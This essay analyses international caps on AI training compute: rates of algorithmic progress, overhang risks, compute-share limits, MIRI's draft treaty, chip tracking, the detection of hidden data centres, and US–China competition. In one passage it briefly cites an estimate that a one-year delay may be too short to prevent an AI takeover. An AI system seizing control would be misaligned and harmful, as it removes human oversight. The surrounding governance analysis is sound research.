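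The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a different explanation for Anthropic's faster progress in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Perhaps Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later. If so, its speedup was a one-time increase that OpenAI had already had, and is little evidence of whether AI is speeding up AI research.

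Davidson takes METR's findings more at face value. He writes in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of compute for experiments. That counts against the strongest claims that compute limits research, but he thinks a shortage could still appear later. For a cap, this leaves g very uncertain in both directions.

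### What OpenAI's loss curve shows

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its pre-trained models, measured on the same held-out code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

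The size of the change depends on how one draws the trend lines. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and METR warns against comparing the two companies' curves directly because they used different test data. METR's own capability index and Epoch AI's show no matching change in trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, and that using them better can raise benchmark scores while pre-training loss hardly changes.

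The curve also doesn't show why the loss fell. Larger training runs and better methods both lower loss, but only better methods would help a developer who has to stay under a cap. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research along with its unused compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz likewise notes that pre-training loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The curve is therefore weak evidence that AI has made algorithmic research seven times faster. If gw is right, though, what happened at OpenAI is a small example of what critics of a pause expect to happen on a larger scale.

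### The overhang argument

Critics fear that a cap would build up an overhang, a stock of unused progress that someone could apply all at once. While the cap was in force, researchers would keep improving methods in small experiments, and factories would keep making chips. If the agreement then lapsed, a state broke it, or a thief took the best methods to a country outside it, anyone with enough chips could combine years of better methods with a very large run. Lorica reports a similar worry at Anthropic that, under limits on pre-training, companies would spend the time finding better ways to train.

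Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP lasts three years and g stays at 6. Methods are then 216 times as efficient, so the largest legal run has an effective compute of about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in terms of today's methods. A developer who breaks the cap with a run of 10^27 FLOP reaches 2.2 × 10^29, a thousandfold jump in a single run. Without a cap, developers would probably have made the same increase in several steps, and could have found problems in the weaker models before training the stronger ones.

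But a jump in progress when the cap ends does not necessarily make a dangerous model arrive sooner than it would have without the cap. Suppose that a dangerous capability is four years away at the present pace, and that a cap halves the pace for three years. When the cap ends, 2.5 years' worth of progress remains. The capability arrives sooner than it would have without the cap only if developers cover that distance in less than a year, at more than 2.5 times the old pace. If they take 18 months, the cap has delayed the capability by six months. An earlier arrival seems unlikely, because developers who spent those three years training at full scale would presumably have learned at least as much as developers under the cap.

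The overhang argument is stronger if some years are more useful than others. In the example, safety researchers gain three slower years with weaker models, but then have only 18 months to study models that would otherwise have appeared over 2.5 years. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* objects to pauses because they don't maximise the time available in the most critical periods. It recommends layered limits on research compute that change with circumstances, and a deployment tax that depends on capability. The early years would still be worth a lot if governments used them to build institutions, but much less if the plan was to study models that didn't yet show the dangerous behaviour.

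Governments also don't have to lift a cap all at once. They could raise it tenfold at a time and test the new models before the next increase, or keep it indefinitely, as PauseAI would if nobody could guarantee safety. Either approach would prevent a sudden jump by developers who obey the rules, but not by a state that secretly breaks them. That state has more to gain the longer the cap lasts, because g^t keeps growing. The overhang is therefore mainly a reason to doubt a cap that governments expect to abandon or can't enforce.

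### Can the rules keep up?

The simplest remedy is to lower the cap as methods improve. If methods become g times more efficient each year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 / g^t after t years to hold effective compute constant. With g = 6, that means 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP after one year, 2.8 × 10^22 after two and 4.6 × 10^21 after three. Regulators would have to choose the schedule without knowing g. If g were 3.5, the cap after two years would be about 8 × 10^22. If it were 60, the cap would be about 2.8 × 10^20, which a single H100 can perform in half a week. A falling cap works for a while, but it begins to restrict ordinary research and eventually covers runs too small for inspectors to find.

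Governments could instead try to reduce g. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, and PauseAI has proposed limits on publishing such research. A limit on publication would mostly slow the spread of methods between companies. It would do little about discoveries companies already keep to themselves, as Anthropic's redactions show they do. A ban on the research would go further but would be very hard to define. Patel and Han's results suggest that better data contributed more than better model recipes, so the ban would have to cover much of the work of collecting and filtering text. It would also be hard to enforce by counting chips, since one H100 could repeat Patel and Han's largest training run in about three hours. The ban would still slow progress to the extent that researchers obeyed it, particularly if most of them work for a few large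 companies.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. The limit would cover anything that makes models more capable, including experiments, data preparation, training and the AI models that do research inside the company. A thousand small experiments could therefore use up the allowance just as one large run could, whereas a cap on individual training runs would leave them unrestricted.

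The proposal depends on audited disclosures. A company would log every job on its chips, recording details such as the user, chip type and hours. AI classifiers and human reviewers would separate capabilities work from everything else. The company would publish the totals, adjusted for the speed of different chips, and an independent auditor would verify them. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company begins with 64% of its compute in capabilities research, 19% in serving customers and 4% in other research, such as safety. It then moves most of the capabilities compute to the other two uses. The company would also disclose how much of the output produced for customers goes back into training, so that it couldn't disguise producing training data as customer service.

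Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as MIRI's treaty. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail. They also say they can't precisely define capabilities work. Safety research often makes models more useful, and they would count any work that does this as capabilities research, which could discourage companies from doing safety research.

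A limit on the share of compute also loosens as a company grows. Cutting capabilities research from 64% to 15% of a company's compute reduces the amount it gets by a factor of about 4.3. If the company's total compute then doubled every year, capabilities research would have its original amount back in 25 months, unless the permitted share kept falling. This matters less in a short emergency. For that case, an earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, includes the blunter option of temporarily pausing improvements to frontier models. Governments could enforce the pause by making companies use all their compute to run models rather than develop them. Auditors could check this more easily than a 15% limit because they would not have to decide which research counts, but it would also stop the safety research that Larsen and Dean want to expand.

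## Could a halt be enforced, and at what scale would enforcement fail?

Nobody can tell from outside a data center what its computers are calculating, so plans to enforce a cap start with the chips. Very few companies can make the most advanced ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but it is still small. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. One H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much electricity as a small city.

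Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking what known chips are doing. If governments can't track new chips, they can shut the few factories that make them, and if they can't check what a site is doing, they can cut its power. They have no such last resort for a site they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as caps get lower. They also find that existing proposals focus less on this search than on monitoring known sites.

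### MIRI's scheme

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is the most complete plan for all three tasks. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be at a site the government has declared to the treaty's technical body. Countries would have 120 days to gather these chips and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers, which they would update every 90 days. Owners would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while owners of small clusters would move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

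Inside the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the jobs that operators reported. If they still couldn't be confident that no forbidden training run was under way, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. Nuclear oversight offers precedents for this kind of monitoring. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras.

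The timetable is less convincing. Under an appendix to the draft, authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would not register clusters of about 16 until the second year, long after the treaty's own 120-day deadline.

Countries could also request inspections of suspicious sites. The host would have to give access within 24 hours, and no country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. But every member of the treaty's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection, so either could veto one on its own territory. To compensate, the draft lets both countries run independent intelligence efforts and offers asylum to whistleblowers.

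### Checking what the chips are doing

Many of the proposed checks go back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In this design, software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters stored in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then pick chips at random, match each snapshot to a transcript, and check that repeating the training would produce the same snapshot. If no transcript explains a snapshot, the developer may have hidden a run.

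Inspectors would not need to look at every chip. If a fraction f of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, the probability that a random sample of s chips includes at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1% of chips were used in a prohibited training run, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about.

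Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that the vast majority of verification methods need years of research and development. Repeating a training run to check it requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code or parameters, which could be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. Secure hardware attached to existing chips could take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security mechanisms built into chips and expected these to need two to five more years.

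One way to enforce a halt is to limit the connections between chips, which Scher and Thiergart consider feasible with existing technology. Operators would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A group could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little bandwidth, but it couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange updates to the parameters. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. However, the limits would make it harder to serve images and video, and they could become less effective if training methods changed. Reinforcement learning might already be such a change, since a model spends much of that training generating attempts at tasks, which needs less communication between groups.

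Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. A halt that began soon would therefore rely heavily on people inside data centres, which would make it technically easier but politically harder.

### Finding the chips nobody has declared

Satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, but smaller sites are much harder to detect. (An H100-equivalent is AI hardware with the computing power of one H100.) Koopmanschap and Barten attribute this mainly to cooling. A site with 10,000 chips needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. There are also many more small sites to search, with a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325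 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognise data centres from satellite images. The classifier found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed the only four below, which were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the study doesn't show where in that range detection begins to fail. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers with public data can.

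These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

Sales records can fill some of the gap. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. But identifying a chip's owner doesn't establish where the chip is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

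Shavit accepts that untracked chips set a minimum size for the training runs his system could detect, but expects old chips to matter less as hardware improves. Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's computing power. They seem to be right, because a hidden cluster that can exceed a cap today will still be able to next year, and better algorithms will let it train a more capable model.

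Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They expect advances in distributed training to let separate data centres work as one, so inspectors could infer less from the size of each building about what its owner could train. If tracking of new chips worked perfectly, governments would need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement began.

### Which caps could inspectors police?

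The size of a site determines how quickly it could break a cap. MIRI's figure of 10^22 FLOP in a week (604,800 seconds) for 16 H100s gives the speed of one chip:

r ≈ 10^22 / (16 × 604,800) ≈ 10^15 FLOP per second

A site with n chips performs C FLOP in C / (n × r) seconds, which gives these times for three of the proposed caps:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
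|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | 317 years |

MIRI assumes that developers use 8-bit arithmetic and get half of each chip's theoretical speed. Using 16-bit arithmetic would roughly double the times, and lower utilisation would also lengthen them.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is the easiest to enforce. A site just too small for satellites to find reliably would need about three years to reach it, which gives whistleblowers and spies plenty of time to expose the run. Under MIRI's cap of 10^24, a site with 1,000 chips could exceed the limit in 12 days, and one with 100 chips in four months. A stricter cap covers more of the runs that might be dangerous, but developers can break it using sites that inspectors are much less likely to find.

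The higher cap also has problems. A concealed site of 100,000 chips could reach 10^27 FLOP in four months. A model may not need that much compute to be dangerous. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which 10,000 chips could perform in about four months. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, so 10,000 would not be enough to match Anthropic. But each time governments lower a cap to keep up with better algorithms, they will have to look for smaller sites.

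Enforcing the cap that MIRI prefers depends on each government searching its own territory thoroughly, using sales records, interviews and the police, because satellites alone aren't enough. A rival would have good reason to doubt that a government was searching for its own secret project.

### What happens after a violation?

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at the point where inspectors detect a violation. They don't say what response would deter one, or how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. They acknowledge that legal and commercial obstacles and conflicts over sovereignty could stop enforcement before technical limits do, but they don't analyze these problems.

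Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, other countries could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force.

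This procedure is too slow for a large site. By MIRI's figures, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, before the accused country had to acknowledge the complaint. Afterwards, as Shavit points out, the owner could copy the model's parameters undetected, so enforcement would have to stop the run before it finished. Resident inspectors might manage that at a declared site by having the power cut, but this wouldn't work at a site nobody had found.

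The draft's precedents for force are not very reassuring. Iran faced sanctions, sabotage of its uranium centrifuges and, in June 2025, Israeli and American air strikes. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. The two countries that matter most to an AI treaty already have large nuclear arsenals, so bombing their data centres would be far more dangerous, which makes a threat to do so harder to believe. Either could also block a finding against itself, because the Executive Council decides by consensus, and the other would then have to act alone or accept the violation.

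### Would a rival overtake a country that stopped?

Countries may also refuse to halt because they fear that others won't. PauseAI holds that a long pause has to be global. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute responded to concerns about China by arguing that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. Two years later, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. On that estimate, a six-month pause would use up almost all of the US lead, and an indefinite pause would eliminate it. Scher and colleagues add that if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

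In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack argues that these comparisons focus on the wrong lead. He says America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which he thinks matters more than being a few months ahead in research. The ratio was probably lower a year earlier, when RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, or about 6.4 to 1.

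Parrack expects nine times the compute to make research less than nine times as fast. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The United States could therefore slow down considerably, still keep pace with China, and use the rest of its compute for safety work and for running AI systems in the economy and the military. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research. The United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much.

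He considers three objections: China might pool its compute while American companies remain divided, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. Pooling would considerably reduce the American advantage, since no single American company controls all nine units. The second objection is plausible too. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, has published a scenario for 2028 in which the United States leaves loopholes open and Chinese companies catch up.

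Slowing American companies might also slow Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project argues that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) attributes part of China's capability to its own chips, talent and data, and part to American models and smuggled chips. Policymakers therefore can't infer from today's gap how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. The larger the American-derived part, the safer it would be to slow down alone, but nobody has a good measure of that part.

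Parrack's argument supports pacing better than a unilateral cap. He wants American companies to keep doing research, but more slowly, and to speed up if they need to. Under a strict cap, they couldn't use their extra compute for larger training runs. If China kept training, its models could eventually become much more capable, and running nine times as many copies of a weaker model might not make up for that.

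A compute lead large enough to let the United States slow down could also make an agreement unattractive to China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. China might accept an equal cap on training runs more easily, because its companies could train models as large as anyone else's. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead under their treaty.
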